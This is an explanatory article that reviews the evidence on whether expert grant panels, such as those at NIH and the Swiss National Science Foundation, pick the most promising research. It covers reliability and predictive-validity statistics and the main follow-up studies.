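# Evidence on whether expert grant review panels identify the most promising research

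## How grant panels choose, and how their choices can be checked

Funders usually divide research money by grant peer review. Scientists send proposals to a funder, a panel of other scientists scores them, and the funder pays for the best-scored ones until its budget runs out. The cutoff rank or score is called the funding line. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, and the Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF), which supports research in all fields, both choose this way. Smaller funders do too, including some that support AI alignment (research on making AI systems act as intended), where the reviewers come from a small, close-knit field.

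### One proposal, two panels

Take an invented case: a cell biologist asks for four years of money to test whether a neglected protein drives a liver disease.

At NIH, a committee of scientists called a study section reviews each proposal. At least three members write critiques and give preliminary scores from 1 (exceptional) to 9, according to NIH's *Request for Information (RFI) on Proposed Changes to Reporting Outcomes* (2026). These scores determine which proposals the committee discusses, ordinarily the better-scoring half. But a lapse in US government funding in late 2025 left a backlog of meetings, and under NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026) most committees will discuss only 30–35% of applications up to the January 2027 round. The middle third is labelled "competitive but not discussed". These applications receive written critiques but no overall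 score, and NIH staff may still recommend them for funding.

If the panel discusses the biologist's proposal, every voting member scores it, including those who wrote no critique. NIH averages the scores, rounds the average to one decimal place, and multiplies it by ten to get the overall impact score. An average of 1.34, for example, becomes 1.3 and then 13, according to *Grant stage indicator*, a guide from NIH's infectious disease institute (NIAID). Many applications also receive a percentile from 0 (best) to 100 (worst). *Scoring and Summary Statements*, from NIH's neurology institute (NINDS), explains that the percentile ranks an application against those the same study section reviewed at its last three meetings. This corrects for some of the difference between strict and generous committees, but not for differences in the quality of their applicants.

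Staff at the relevant NIH institute weigh the score against the institute's priorities and budget, and the institute's director makes the decision. About half the institutes used to set a funding line, which NIH calls a "payline", and funded most proposals within it. NIH (2025) told them to stop relying on paylines from the January 2026 round. In August 2026 the agency proposed going further by withholding final scores and percentiles from applicants and program staff, who would learn only whether a proposal came in the top quarter, in the second quarter, or below the cut for discussion. NIH's stated reasons included the scores' "imperfect discriminative ability". Comments closed on 13 October, and on 2 November the pseudonymous biomedical researcher DrugMonkey (2026) still described the change as a proposal in *NIH grant review when selection for funding is based on vibes*. DrugMonkey puts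 NIH's overall success rate at about 13% in fiscal year 2025, down from about 20% in recent years. At 13%, the cutoff falls among proposals that nearly all scored well, which are the hardest to tell apart.

In Switzerland, the same proposal would first go to at least two outside experts, most of them based abroad, who grade it from 1 to 9, with 9 the best grade. Two or more panel members, the referees, then judge how useful those reviews are and write their own independent recommendations. The panel can set aside clearly weak proposals without a full discussion, though any member may bring one back for discussion. SNSF's *Guidelines for reviewers and referees* (2025) also require reviewers to withdraw if they work at the applicant's institution or have published with the applicant in the past five years as part of a close collaboration.

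After the discussion, each panel member votes electronically, and nobody sees anyone else's grade until all the votes are in. A member may give a different grade from the referees. If the gap is three points or more and the reason isn't evident, the chair can ask the member to explain it afterwards.

The larger difference from NIH is that the SNSF doesn't rank proposals by their mean panel scores. Suppose four members give a proposal 7 and a generous fifth member gives it 9, for a mean of 7.4. If a conflict of interest keeps the generous member from voting on an equally good proposal, that proposal gets 7.0 and ranks lower for no scientific reason. The SNSF therefore uses Bayesian ranking, a statistical model that compares each proposal with every other and allows for the voters' scoring habits and for chance. A committee of its Research Council then sets the funding line based on the ranking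 and the budget, according to the SNSF's *Evaluation procedure*. The committee may draw lots when the line falls within a group of proposals that the panel couldn't separate.

### Agreement, forecasting and the effect of money

Asking whether grant panels work can mean asking at least three things: whether reviewers agree with each other, whether their scores predict how the research turns out, and whether the funding itself improves the research. People can easily mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to the others.

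Inter-rater reliability is how consistently different reviewers tell the same proposals apart. Predictive validity is how well review scores forecast the later results of the research. Reviewers can agree with each other even when their scores predict results poorly. For example, three reviewers might have trained at the same school, where they learned that a certain imaging method can't work. On NIH's scale, where lower scores are better, all three give four proposals 2, 3, 4 and 8, with the 8 going to the one that relies on the imaging method. The funder pays for the first two. Ten years later, another country's funder has backed the method and it has changed the field. The reviewers agreed perfectly but misjudged the most important proposal. This is a shared error, a mistake that several reviewers make together because they have the same training, beliefs or contacts. Adding a fourth reviewer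 from the same school would have made the panel more confident but no more accurate. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, where they say that very high agreement may be a sign that reviewers are too alike to catch what the others miss.

Agreement still matters, because a score that is mostly noise can't forecast anything. Reliability sets a ceiling on validity. It doesn't supply it.

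A separate problem is that the grant itself may raise researchers' output. If a panel funds ten applicants and rejects ten, and the winners go on to publish twice as much, the panel may have chosen well, or any ten applicants might have done the same with a grant. Gallo and Glisson (2018), in *External Tests of Peer Review Validity Via Impact Measures*, stress how hard it is to separate these explanations, and they cite some studies that compared researchers' output before and after a grant and found no effect of the funding. Winning can also lead to more funding later, so a panel's decision can help cause the success that seems to confirm it was right. Gigerenzer, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, describe a competition whose winners just above the line went on to collect more than twice as much later funding as those just below it,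 partly because the losers stopped applying.

### Putting numbers on agreement

The standard measure of reliability is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between proposals. If the ICC is 1, the score depends only on the proposal.

Suppose the scores have a total variance of 4 (variance is the average squared distance from the mean). Differences between proposals contribute 1. The other 3 come from which reviewers read each proposal, how strict they are and their mood that day. A single reviewer's score then has an ICC of 1/4, or 0.25. Averaging helps because the quirks of independent reviewers partly cancel. Averaging four reviewers' scores reduces the 3 to 3/4, so the panel mean has an ICC of 1/(1 + 0.75), or about 0.57. Reaching 0.75, a common threshold for "good" reliability, takes nine reviewers.

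Hesselberg and colleagues collected nearly 135,000 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found single-reviewer intraclass correlations (ICCs) between 0.18 and 0.29. A typical application had three to five reviewers, and averaging their scores raised the ICC to between 0.50 and 0.65. They estimated that the funders would need between 8 and about 14 reviewers per application to reach 0.75.

Reliability in this sense differs from closeness of scores. Reviewers who give every application a 5 agree perfectly, but their scores don't help the funder choose between applications. Norwegian data on four funders illustrate the difference. At the Foundation Dam, a health funder, reviewers' scores were on average only 0.54 points from the application's mean on a seven-point scale, the smallest gap of the four. The Kavli Trust had the largest gap, 1.00, but its single-reviewer ICC was higher, at 0.26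 against 0.18. Its scores spread over much more of the scale, so the differences between applications were larger relative to the disagreement among reviewers.

The ICC has another weakness that matters for close-knit panels. It counts any preference the reviewers share as a difference between proposals, even if that preference has nothing to do with quality. If every reviewer adds a point for a famous applicant, for example, the ICC rises. The calculation for adding reviewers also assumes that their errors are independent, but averaging the scores of nine reviewers does not remove an error they all share.

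### Putting numbers on forecasts

When a study sorts projects into successes and failures, researchers often report the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. A coin toss gives 0.5 and a perfect forecast gives 1. Suppose five funded projects, listed from best score to worst, turn out as success, failure, success, failure, failure. The first success ranks above all three failures and the second ranks above two, so the score orders five of the six possible success-failure pairs correctly, an AUC of 0.83. Gigerenzer and colleagues cite an AUC of 0.54 for NIH grants with percentile scores of 20 or better, which is close to chance.

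That 0.54 comes from a narrow band of good scores, which makes forecasts look worse. This effect, called range restriction, weakens a correlation when researchers observe only a narrow band of cases, such as funded grants. Suppose a funder pays for all ten proposals in a round and, in order of rank, they later yield 8, 10, 8, 6, 7, 5, 4, 2, 3 and 1 papers. The correlation between rank and papers is about −0.94 (negative because rank 1 is the best), so the panel forecast very well. If the funder could afford only the top three, the observable results would be 8, 10 and 8, and the correlation would be exactly zero. The panel would be just as skilled, but researchers couldn't see how the other seven proposals would have turned out.

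Reliability falls in the same way. If we kept only the strongest proposals in the earlier example, so that the variance between them fell from 1 to 0.2 while the reviewers' disagreement stayed at 3, the ICC would drop from 0.25 to 0.06. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* cites seven earlier studies with multiple-reviewer ICCs between 0.00 and 0.50. Several of these studies used a restricted set of applications, in one case the top 18%. Data on the full range gave higher values.

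A flat relationship between review scores and later outcomes among funded grants doesn't prove that a panel can't tell good proposals from bad. But a funder with money for 13% of applications faces its hardest decisions among the strong ones, where a panel's ability to reliably spot the bottom half is little help.

### What counts as a success

All of these figures depend on how a good result is defined. Gallo and Glisson found only 48 studies that tested review decisions against measures of research impact. Of these, 69% used publication or citation counts, and only a quarter used more than one kind of measure.

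Counting papers is the simplest method, but it gives a trivial paper the same weight as an important one and treats a project that publishes nothing as a failure. Gallo and Glisson reexamined 227 funded grants from one biomedical program and found that 33% had produced no publications. Some of those projects presumably produced nothing useful, but others may have shown that a promising idea was false, which would save other laboratories years of work if they heard about it.

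Citations, the number of times later papers refer to a piece of work, come closer to measuring influence. Most follow-up work relies on them because they are easy to collect, exist for thousands of grants at once, and reflect the judgment of many scientists who had no part in the funding decision. Analysts can also adjust them for field and year. But citations rise with the number of co-authors and the prestige of the journal, and they depend on whether the results were positive. Gallo and Glisson quote critics who observe that exaggerated or invalid findings often attract more citations than sound ones. A panel that backed careful studies with null results would then look worse than one that backed studies with exaggerated findings. Past citations are also among the best predictors of future citations, so a panel could appear to forecast well simply by choosing people who were already well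 known.

Some researchers count only highly cited papers, such as those in the top 10% on their topic. This measure is closer to what funders say they want, but it has the same faults as other measures based on citations, and its estimates are noisier because it counts fewer papers.

Patents capture practical use that citations can miss. They suit drug chemistry better than ecology or pure mathematics, and as Gigerenzer and colleagues note, people still dispute whether patents drive innovation or obstruct it. Every measure can also be applied too early, before the research has shown its value. The European Research Council was funding work on mRNA vaccines for cancer years before the COVID-19 pandemic, when others quickly adapted that research, so an evaluation in 2018 would have missed most of its value.

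Panel choices are hardest to check when breakthroughs are rare. If one grant in 500 leads to a breakthrough, a study of 1,000 grants will include about two, far too few to show whether the panel scores such projects well. Breakthroughs that the panel turned down may not appear in the data. Scores could correlate fairly well with citations across the other 998 grants even if the panel systematically rejected the most important ideas. If a funder wants to find those few projects, average citations are weak evidence for or against the panel's choices.

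### Which studies can answer which question

Researchers test predictive validity when they compare the review scores of funded grants with later papers and citations, but they can do so only above the funding line, where range restriction fully applies. Some avoid this problem by comparing the track records that funded and rejected applicants had before the decision. The funding can't have affected those records, but the comparison shows only whether the panel recognized past performance.

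Giving the same proposals to separate reviewers or panels measures reliability, but it can't expose an error they all share. Experiments and records of who reviewed whom provide better evidence of bias. They can show whether novelty, or a tie between reviewer and applicant, changes a score when quality is equal. They don't always show that the change made the score less accurate, since a reviewer who knows an applicant may know something useful.

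The effect of funding is easiest to isolate when chance, or something close to it, decided who was funded. Researchers can compare applicants just above and just below a funding line. Partial lotteries, in which reviewers screen the proposals and chance decides among some of those that pass, allow a cleaner comparison because the winners and losers of the draw differ only by luck. The draw can't show whether the reviewers screened well, because it excludes the proposals they had already rejected. Trials of machine learning reviews and other selection rules can show whether a different method would have forecast success better from the same proposals, but only by the measure of success the researchers chose.

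## Follow-up studies of funded grants

Researchers name their NIH grants in the resulting papers, so anyone with access to the review scores can compare them with what each grant produced. Danielle Li and Leila Agha made the largest such comparison in *Big names or big ideas* (2015) and concluded that panels add useful information. A year later, another team analyzed most of the same grants and got quite similar numbers, but concluded that the scores are a poor guide to the choices NIH actually faces.

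### Li and Agha's 137,215 grants

Li and Agha studied R01 grants, NIH's standard award for a research project, from 1980 to 2008. For each grant, they counted the papers that acknowledged it within five years of approval, the citations those papers had received by 2013, and the patents that acknowledged the grant or cited its papers. They excluded rejected applications because receiving a grant can itself raise output, which would have distorted the comparison.

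The average percentile score of these grants was 14.2, with a standard deviation (a rough measure of how far a typical score lies from the average) of 10.17 points. Li and Agha report their results for two grants one standard deviation apart, such as one at the 5th percentile and one at about the 15th.

They used Poisson regression, a method for counts in which each extra point of score multiplies the expected count by a fixed factor. With all their controls included, the coefficient for citations was −0.0158 per point. A grant with a score 10.17 points worse is therefore expected to receive 14.8% fewer citations, since e^(−0.0158 × 10.17) is about 0.852.

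A panel could get a result like this without reading any proposals, just by favoring people at famous universities, so Li and Agha added controls for rival explanations one at a time. The table shows how much output drops when a score is 10.17 points worse. Each model includes the controls from the models above it, and the figures for models 4 and 5 are calculated from the published coefficients.

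| Model | Control added | Fewer citations | Fewer publications |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | None | 18.6% | 14.6% |
| 2 | Study section, year and NIH institute | 19.6% | 8.8% |
| 3 | Applicant's past papers and citations | 15.2% | 7.4% |
| 4 | Degrees and years of experience | 15.4% | 7.5% |
| 5 | Previous NIH grants | 15.2% | 7.4% |
| 6 | Rank of institution, gender and ethnicity | 14.8% | 7.3% |

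Model 2 compares only grants that the same committee reviewed in the same year. This removes much of the link between review scores and publications but does not weaken the link with citations. Model 3 adds the applicant's publication record, which reduces the citation coefficient by about a quarter. The results barely change in later models.

Li and Agha take this stability as a sign that prestige and connections aren't the main reason the scores predict grant outcomes. That's reasonable, but the evidence is a bit weaker than it looks, because an applicant's degrees, past grants and university probably overlap heavily with the publication record. Adding them was therefore unlikely to change much. Reviewers may also know things that aren't in any database, such as which laboratories do careful work.

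The six models also omit the size of the award. Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, found that NIH institutes cut the budget and length of projects before funding them, and cut more when the score was worse. Some of the 14.8% could therefore be due to differences in funding.

The scores were most predictive for the most highly cited papers and among the best-scored grants. A score 10.17 points worse was associated with 16.0% fewer papers among the 5% most cited of their year, 19.1% fewer among the top 1%, and 22.1% fewer among the top 0.1%. Grants with scores near 0 produced about 0.05 more top-0.1% papers each than grants near the 10th percentile. Such papers are so rare that 0.05 is about the average for a grant. Between the 20th and 30th percentiles, the difference was only 0.0004. Clancy, in *What does peer review know?*, finds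 even the gap among the best-scored grants underwhelming and suggests that really accurate reviewers might have produced something like a tenfold gap.

Li and Agha found no evidence that panels help by screening out work that nobody will cite. If anything, grants with better scores produced slightly more papers in the bottom half of the citation distribution.

They also think it unlikely that NIH systematically rejects high-potential proposals, because better scores went with higher-impact research among the grants it funded. This doesn't follow, since the sample excludes the proposals that panels rejected.

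### A reanalysis of the best-scored grants

In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) objected that many of the grants in Li and Agha's data had scores that would have almost no chance of being funded today. They limited their analysis to the 102,740 grants with a percentile of 20 or better, because NIH's funding cutoff has seldom been more lenient than that.

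Within this group, the percentile score accounted for 0.78% of the variation in a simple straight-line fit. It accounted for 0.98% in a random forest, which averages many decision trees and can fit curved relationships. The AUC for telling the more-cited half of the grants from the less-cited half was 0.54. The average percentile was 9.2 in the more-cited half and 9.9 in the less-cited half, with a standard deviation of about 5.6 points within each half, so the two halves' scores overlapped almost completely. Of 1,987 grants with a percentile of 0, the best possible score, 334 produced no citations.

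Fang and colleagues concluded that reviewers might as well pick out the top 20% and let chance or the agency's priorities decide among them.

A rough calculation shows how this fits with Li and Agha's 14.8%. Their average grant received 291 citations, so a change of one standard deviation in score shifts citations by about 43 (14.8% of 291). But the standard deviation of citations was 574, because a few grants received thousands while the median grant received 116. The correlation is therefore about 43/574, or 0.075 (strictly, it's negative, since a low percentile is good). Squaring it gives the share of variation in citations that the score accounts for, about 0.6%.

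Model 1 matches the reanalysis more closely and is a fairer comparison, because neither uses controls. In model 1 the drop is 18.6%, or 54 citations, which gives a correlation of 0.094 and explains 0.9% of the variance.

This estimate is approximate because the percentages come from a model in which effects multiply, the 574 includes differences between fields and years that most of the models remove, and the reanalysis stops at the 20th percentile. But these limitations are unlikely to raise the share from 1% to 10%.

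The disagreement is mostly about how useful such a weak relationship is. If a funder compares 100 grants that scored around 5 with 100 that scored around 15, the expected gap is 43 citations per grant, but chance alone typically moves the gap by about 81 (574 × √(2/100)). The better-scored group would come out behind roughly three times in ten. Even a small average advantage adds up over the thousands of grants NIH funds, but a foundation that makes a dozen a year would hardly notice it.

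Researchers also disagree about whether percentile scores between 3 and 20, where lower is better, help predict citations. Fang and colleagues found that grants scoring 2 or better received significantly more citations than all the worse-scored groups, and that no such gap appeared from 3 onward. But their test required a significant difference even between neighboring scores. They estimate that a one-point better score corresponds to 9.6 more citations. With about 5,000 grants at each score, chance shifts the difference between neighboring averages by about 12 citations, so the test would usually miss a real difference of 9.6. Still, Li and Agha's smoothed curves flatten as scores get worse, so the relationship is probably weaker in this range than among the very best scores.

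Clancy suspects that the results differ partly because the analyses use different models. The reanalysis uses raw citation counts, so one grant with 8,000 citations can outweigh many ordinary ones. Li and Agha's model works in proportions, so going from 50 citations to 100 counts as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. Clancy prefers their approach for such skewed data, but thinks both analyses show that the scores aren't very informative.

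Fang and colleagues also warn that even their weak correlation may be too high. Citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004 while funding lines got tighter, so newer grants tend to have both better scores and more citations. Li and Agha account for this in their model 2 by comparing grants from the same year, and the link between scores and citations doesn't shrink.

### Smaller studies with conflicting results

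Before Li and Agha, the published evidence from NIH was less favorable to peer review. Danthi, Wu and colleagues (2014), in *Percentile Ranking and Citation Impact of a Large Cohort*, followed 1,492 cardiovascular R01 grants that NIH's heart, lung and blood institute (NHLBI) funded between 2001 and 2008. They found no association between percentile scores and citations, except perhaps at the very best scores. An earlier analysis, cited by Fang and colleagues, covered just over 400 renewed grants at NIH's general medical sciences institute and found no correlation between scores and the number of publications.

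Small samples explain some of this. If the true correlation is 0.075, a study of 400 grants will find a statistically significant correlation, by the usual standard, only about a third of the time. A study of 1,492 should find one about four times in five, so chance is a less plausible explanation for the NHLBI result. The true correlation may have been lower there. If it was 0.05, a study of that size would miss it about half the time.

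In *Predicting Productivity Returns on Investment*, Lauer, Danthi and colleagues (2015) studied 6,873 new cardiovascular grants that NHLBI funded from 1980 to 2011. They counted a paper as a success if it drew more citations than 90% of papers of the same type, topic and year. The grants yielded 62,468 papers, and 22% of them met that standard, more than double the 10% rate for papers in general. But this doesn't show that the panels chose well, because the rejected applicants' papers might also have exceeded that 10% rate.

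Within the funded group, Lauer and colleagues found a modest association between better scores and more of these top papers. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.52 for telling grants that produced at least one top paper from grants that produced none. That is even closer to chance (0.5) than the 0.54 across all of NIH.

The most favorable of the smaller studies comes from outside NIH. *The Validation of Peer Review through Research Impact Measures* (Gallo, Carpenter and colleagues, 2014) examined a biomedical program, unnamed for contractual reasons, that funded 227 of the 2,063 applications it received between 1999 and 2006. The panels had about ten reviewers each, most of them new every year. The researchers reported that review scores accounted for 44% of the variation in citations, after adjusting for the age of the papers.

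The 44% applies to averages, so it isn't directly comparable with NIH's 1%. Gallo and colleagues grouped grants with the same score, averaged each group's citations, and fitted a line through the 21 averages. Averaging hides the variation among grants with the same score. Suppose three grants that scored 1.5 receive 0, 5 and 40 citations, three that scored 2.5 receive 0, 1 and 29, and three that scored 3.5 receive 1, 2 and 12. The averages are 15, 10 and 5, which give an R² of 1, but the R² for the nine individual grants is 0.09.

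Their comparison of grants that scored 1.7 or better with the rest is a better guide to individual grants. The difference was statistically significant, and their test statistic corresponds to about 3% of the variation. They had also removed as an outlier one grant with an excellent score of 1.3 and far more citations than the others. Removing it prevents one grant from creating the whole trend, but it also leaves out exactly the kind of success funders hope a panel will spot.

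Even at 3%, the program's scores did better than NIH's. Gallo and colleagues suggest this may be because the program assembled its panels to fit each year's topics, didn't allow resubmissions, and sometimes funded proposals that NIH's cutoffs would have excluded, which gave them a wider range of scores to study. They also found no relationship between the size of a grant and its citations. This makes it less likely that bigger budgets explain Li and Agha's result, at least if grant size and citations are related in similar ways in the two programs.

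### What the missing applications could change

Lindner and Nakamura think no study of this kind can test whether NIH's panels forecast well. Both worked at the NIH center that runs most of the agency's peer review, so they had a stake in the answer. But their objections are serious, and they also apply to findings that favor the panels.

Their main objection is range restriction. NIH funded 17.4% of the 39,337 new R01 applications they examined from 2007 and 2008, and 97% of those funded had percentiles of 30 or better. To show how much range restriction can weaken a correlation, they cite a test that the psychologist Thorndike developed to select trainee pilots. Test scores correlated 0.64 with completing pilot training among all applicants, but only 0.18 among the 13% with the best scores.

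The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of the NIH correlation if NIH funded everyone. In Li and Agha's data, 43 citations per 10.17 points is about 4.2 citations per percentile point. If the scores of all applicants were spread evenly from 0 to 100, their standard deviation would be about 29 points instead of 10. One standard deviation would then correspond to a difference of about 122 citations instead of 43. The standard deviation of citations would grow slightly, from 574 to about 585. Dividing 122 by 585 gives a correlation of about 0.2, nearly three times the 0.075 among funded grants.

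A correlation of 0.2 still accounts for only about 4% of the variation. The estimate also depends on the relationship being linear across the full range of scores, which is untested because NIH rarely funds proposals from the bottom half. The relationship must flatten somewhere, because at 4.2 citations per percentile point, a line through the average grant reaches zero citations at about the 83rd percentile and predicts negative citations for worse scores. Li and Agha's curves already flatten between the 20th and 30th percentiles, which would make 0.2 too high. But if many of the rejected proposals had flaws that would have made the project fail, the true correlation could be higher.

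NIH doesn't fund strictly in order of score, which also complicates follow-up studies. Lindner and Nakamura estimate that about 15% of the funded applications were chosen over others with better scores. Institute staff presumably picked applications they thought the panel had underrated, and they often negotiated changes before releasing the money. The score still reflects the original proposal, even if the researchers fixed its worst problem.

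If the staff choose well, the poorly scored grants in the data are the best of a weak group, which makes panels look worse than they are. Li and Agha found a similar pattern in the 1% of their grants with percentiles above 50, where worse scores went with more citations. The budget cuts mentioned earlier have the opposite effect, since less money could make poorly scored projects less productive. Nobody knows how much the two effects cancel out.

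Lindner and Nakamura say a proper test would fund projects chosen at random from the whole range of scores. They're right if the aim is to judge panels across all applications. But a funder that can pay for only the top tenth or fifth has to choose among proposals much like those in the reanalysis, which gives direct evidence that panels are weak at forecasting how such proposals will turn out.

### Grants from below the funding line

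In 2009, the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act, a US stimulus law, gave NIH extra money with little warning. NIH spent $1.7 billion of it on projects that it wouldn't normally have funded. This let researchers study the results of some projects that would otherwise have narrowly missed funding.

*Citation Impact of NHLBI R01 Grants* (Danthi, Wu and colleagues, 2015) compared 165 NHLBI grants funded by stimulus money with 458 that had met the usual funding line. The stimulus grants were shorter and smaller. Wang reports that the two groups' citation impact per million dollars was statistically indistinguishable. This doesn't prove that they were equal, because a moderate difference could easily go unnoticed with only 165 stimulus grants and such noisy citation counts.

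Park, Lee and Kim (2015), in *Project selection in NIH*, used the same event to compare regular and stimulus projects across more than one institute. According to Clancy, regular projects produced 13% more publications on average and had a 7% chance of producing a paper among the 5% most cited, against 4% for stimulus projects. The regular projects also varied more in quality, which the researchers take as evidence against the complaint that NIH is too cautious.

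The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because one measures output per dollar and the other measures output per project. A short, small grant should produce less in total. Output per dollar matters more to a funder with a fixed budget, since the money for one regular grant might pay for more than one smaller grant.

Neither study shows how well a panel distinguishes between proposals close to the funding cutoff. As Clancy points out, the regularly funded group includes the best-scored proposals, where Li and Agha found the scores most informative. The stimulus projects also weren't a random sample of rejected proposals, because NIH still chose which ones to fund.

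### Studies that also follow rejected applicants

Researchers can avoid the missing-applicant problem by following everyone who applied. Bornmann, Wallon and Ledin (2008), in *Does the Committee Peer Review Select the Best Applicants for Funding?*, did this for two programs of the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), one for postdoctoral fellowships and the other for people who have recently set up their own laboratories. In both, an expert interviews the applicant, committee members score each application from 1 to 10, and the committee meets to decide.

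Bornmann and colleagues compared the later publications of approved and rejected applicants to two EMBO programs. EMBO had approved 130 of 668 fellowship applicants from 1998 and 39 of 297 laboratory heads who applied in 2001 and 2002. In both programs, the approved applicants went on to publish 31% more papers than the rejected ones. Later papers by approved fellows drew 22% more citations each, and those by approved laboratory heads drew 49% more. Bornmann and colleagues still judged that 26% to 48% of the committees' decisions had over- or underestimated the applicant.

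These figures look much better than NIH's, but they include any benefit from winning. Approved fellows were already 53% ahead in citations to papers they had written before applying, and approved laboratory heads were 41% ahead, so the committees favored people whose earlier work was influential. The fellows' lead seems to have shrunk afterwards, though the estimates are too imprecise to be sure.

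*The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* pools six studies of medical grants and shows a similar pattern. The studies compared winners and losers over four to five years. Before the award, winners averaged 15.0 papers and losers 11.3. Afterwards they averaged 17.6 and 12.9, so 3.7 papers of the final 4.7-paper gap existed before the award.

The effect of winning a grant on a researcher's later output depends on the program. *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* covers successful and unsuccessful NIH applications from 1980 to 2000. A standard research grant led to about one extra publication over five years, an increase of 7%. The effect may be this small partly because rejected applicants often find money elsewhere. If that's typical, comparing the later publications of NIH's winners and losers wouldn't greatly overstate how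 well its panels pick productive researchers.

Winning a grant can have a far larger effect on small companies. Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, studied US Department of Energy grants to small firms for developing new technology. National Academies slides on this work list 5,021 ranked applications in 428 competitions, with an average of 10.6 applicants and 1.7 awards per competition. Howell compared firms just above the cutoff with firms just below it, which should have been about equally promising. An early-stage award roughly doubled a firm's chance of later attracting venture capital.

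Howell's comparison measures the effect of the funding, so it isn't evidence that the rankings predicted success. According to Howell (2014), government officials made the rankings, so even if the rankings did predict success, they would be imperfect evidence about panels of scientists.

Rejected grant proposals are hard to track because many of the projects are never carried out. More recent studies avoid this problem by using other kinds of submissions. Wang, for example, uses papers rejected by a computer science conference.

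### Track records as a rival predictor

If review scores predict so little, funders might do better to look at applicants' past productivity. Kaltman, Evans and colleagues (2014), in *Prior publication productivity, grant percentile ranking, and topic-normalized citation impact*, tested this on NHLBI's cardiovascular grants, adjusting citations for field, article type and year. Applicants' earlier productivity predicted the citation impact of their grants, but their review percentile scores did not.

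*Supporting grant reviewers through the scientometric ranking of applicants* similarly reports that reviewers' scores barely correlated with later publications, in a far larger set of 42,905 reviews of 13,303 applications. The strongest predictors were past citations, the number of papers in top-quarter journals and the h-index (an h-index of 20 means 20 papers with at least 20 citations each).

Li and Agha's results suggest that review scores and applicants' track records contain some, but not all, of the same information. The coefficient relating scores to citations fell by about a quarter once they accounted for past publications. Some overlap is expected, since NIH panels see the applicant's record when they score a proposal.

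However, there are good reasons not to replace panels with publication counts. These studies measure success by papers and citations, which favors predictors based on the same measures. Scientists who publish often will probably keep doing so whether or not the new project is good. Established researchers may also attract citations simply because they're established, which sociologists call the Matthew effect. And a funder can't use a track record to choose between two proposals from the same person.

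A systematic review by Guthrie and colleagues (2018) covered 105 studies of grant peer review. As Wang summarizes it, they found that peer review predicts research outcomes only weakly, if at all. The best-documented effect was a bias against innovative work. Selecting on track records would not obviously fix that bias, and it would make things harder for newcomers, for whom a grant may matter most. According to the National Academies slides, the awards in Howell's data had much stronger effects on first-time winners, and some effects appeared only among them.

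## Repeated reviews of the same proposals

One possible reason for such weak forecasts is that the scores are unstable. If a second set of equally qualified reviewers would score the same proposals quite differently, neither set's scores can predict much. The direct test is to review every proposal twice, but funders seldom do this because it doubles the work. Much of the evidence therefore comes from mock panels or from statistical reshuffling of a real panel's scores.

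### A second set of reviewers for 150 proposals

In the late 1970s, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences repeated the reviews of 150 proposals to the National Science Foundation (NSF). Cole, Cole and Simon reported the results in *Chance and Consensus in Peer Review* (1981). The committee took 25 funded and 25 rejected proposals from each of three NSF programs: chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics. About four new reviewers rated each proposal by mail, as NSF's own reviewers had. The researchers then ranked the 50 proposals in each field twice, once by the average ratings from NSF's reviewers and once by those from the new reviewers.

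A quarter of the proposals were in the top half of one ranking and the bottom half of the other, which Cole and colleagues counted as reversed funding decisions. Random decisions would have reversed half, so the observed rate was midway between chance and perfect agreement. Cole and colleagues concluded that a proposal's fate depends about half on the proposal and its applicant and half on the "luck of the reviewer draw".

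Harnad (1985), in *Rational Disagreement in Peer Review*, argues that counting reversals overdramatizes an ordinary correlation and adds no information. The two sets of average ratings correlated at 0.60, 0.66 and 0.62 in the three fields. The arithmetic supports him, because if ratings follow a bell curve, two rankings that correlate at 0.6 will put about 30% of proposals in opposite halves, close to what Cole and colleagues found.

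Harnad also doubts that the switches were reversed decisions. In 1975 these NSF programs funded 36% to 41% of new proposals, so officers weren't choosing from a pool split evenly between funded and rejected proposals. They said they relied heavily on the reviewers' comments as well as the ratings, and in economics they also had advice from a panel, which the repeat left out. Nobody knows which proposals they would have funded based on the new reviews. Still, the correlation of about 0.6 between two averages of four ratings is useful, and it doesn't depend on how officers made funding decisions.

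The share of winners that would lose on a second review depends heavily on the success rate. If the two reviews' scores have a correlation of 0.6 and half the proposals are funded, about 30% of the winners would lose. If only 13% are funded, NIH's success rate in 2025, about 57% would lose, again assuming a bell curve. The reviewers are equally reliable in both cases, but fewer winners score well above the cutoff when it is higher.

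### Resampling the scores of Australian panels

Graves, Barnett and Clarke (2011), in *Funding grant proposals for scientific research*, used existing panel scores to estimate how often funding decisions would change, so they did not have to recruit new reviewers. Panel members had given the scores to 2,705 proposals to Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council in 2009. The council used 45 panels of seven to 13 members and funded 620 proposals, or 23%.

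Their method, the bootstrap, uses the real panel's scores to simulate slightly different panels. Suppose seven members give a proposal 6, 6, 6, 5, 5, 5 and 2 on a scale where higher is better, for a mean of 5.0. The computer draws seven of these scores at random, putting each one back before drawing the next. One sample might include the 2 twice (6, 6, 5, 5, 5, 2, 2, a mean of 4.4) and another might leave it out (6, 6, 6, 6, 5, 5, 5, a mean of 5.6). The researchers repeated this many times for every proposal to see how much its rank changed.

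Of the 620 funded proposals, 365 (59%) fell below the funding line in at least one draw. Of the 2,085 rejected proposals, 80% never reached the line. The panels were therefore fairly consistent about which proposals to reject, but much less consistent about which of the stronger ones to fund.

The 59% is the share of winning proposals that fell below the funding line in at least one of hundreds of draws. People often quote it as the chance that a winner would have lost with other reviewers. A proposal that fell below the line once counts the same as one that did so in half the draws, so the average risk was lower than 59%. But the draws also leave out some of the luck, because they reuse the scores of people who sat in the same room and heard the same discussion, usually led by two assigned spokespeople. A new panel might have had a different discussion. Graves and colleagues expected two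 independent panels to differ more than their own draws did, and proposed an experiment to test this. The machine learning conference NeurIPS has run that kind of test on papers.

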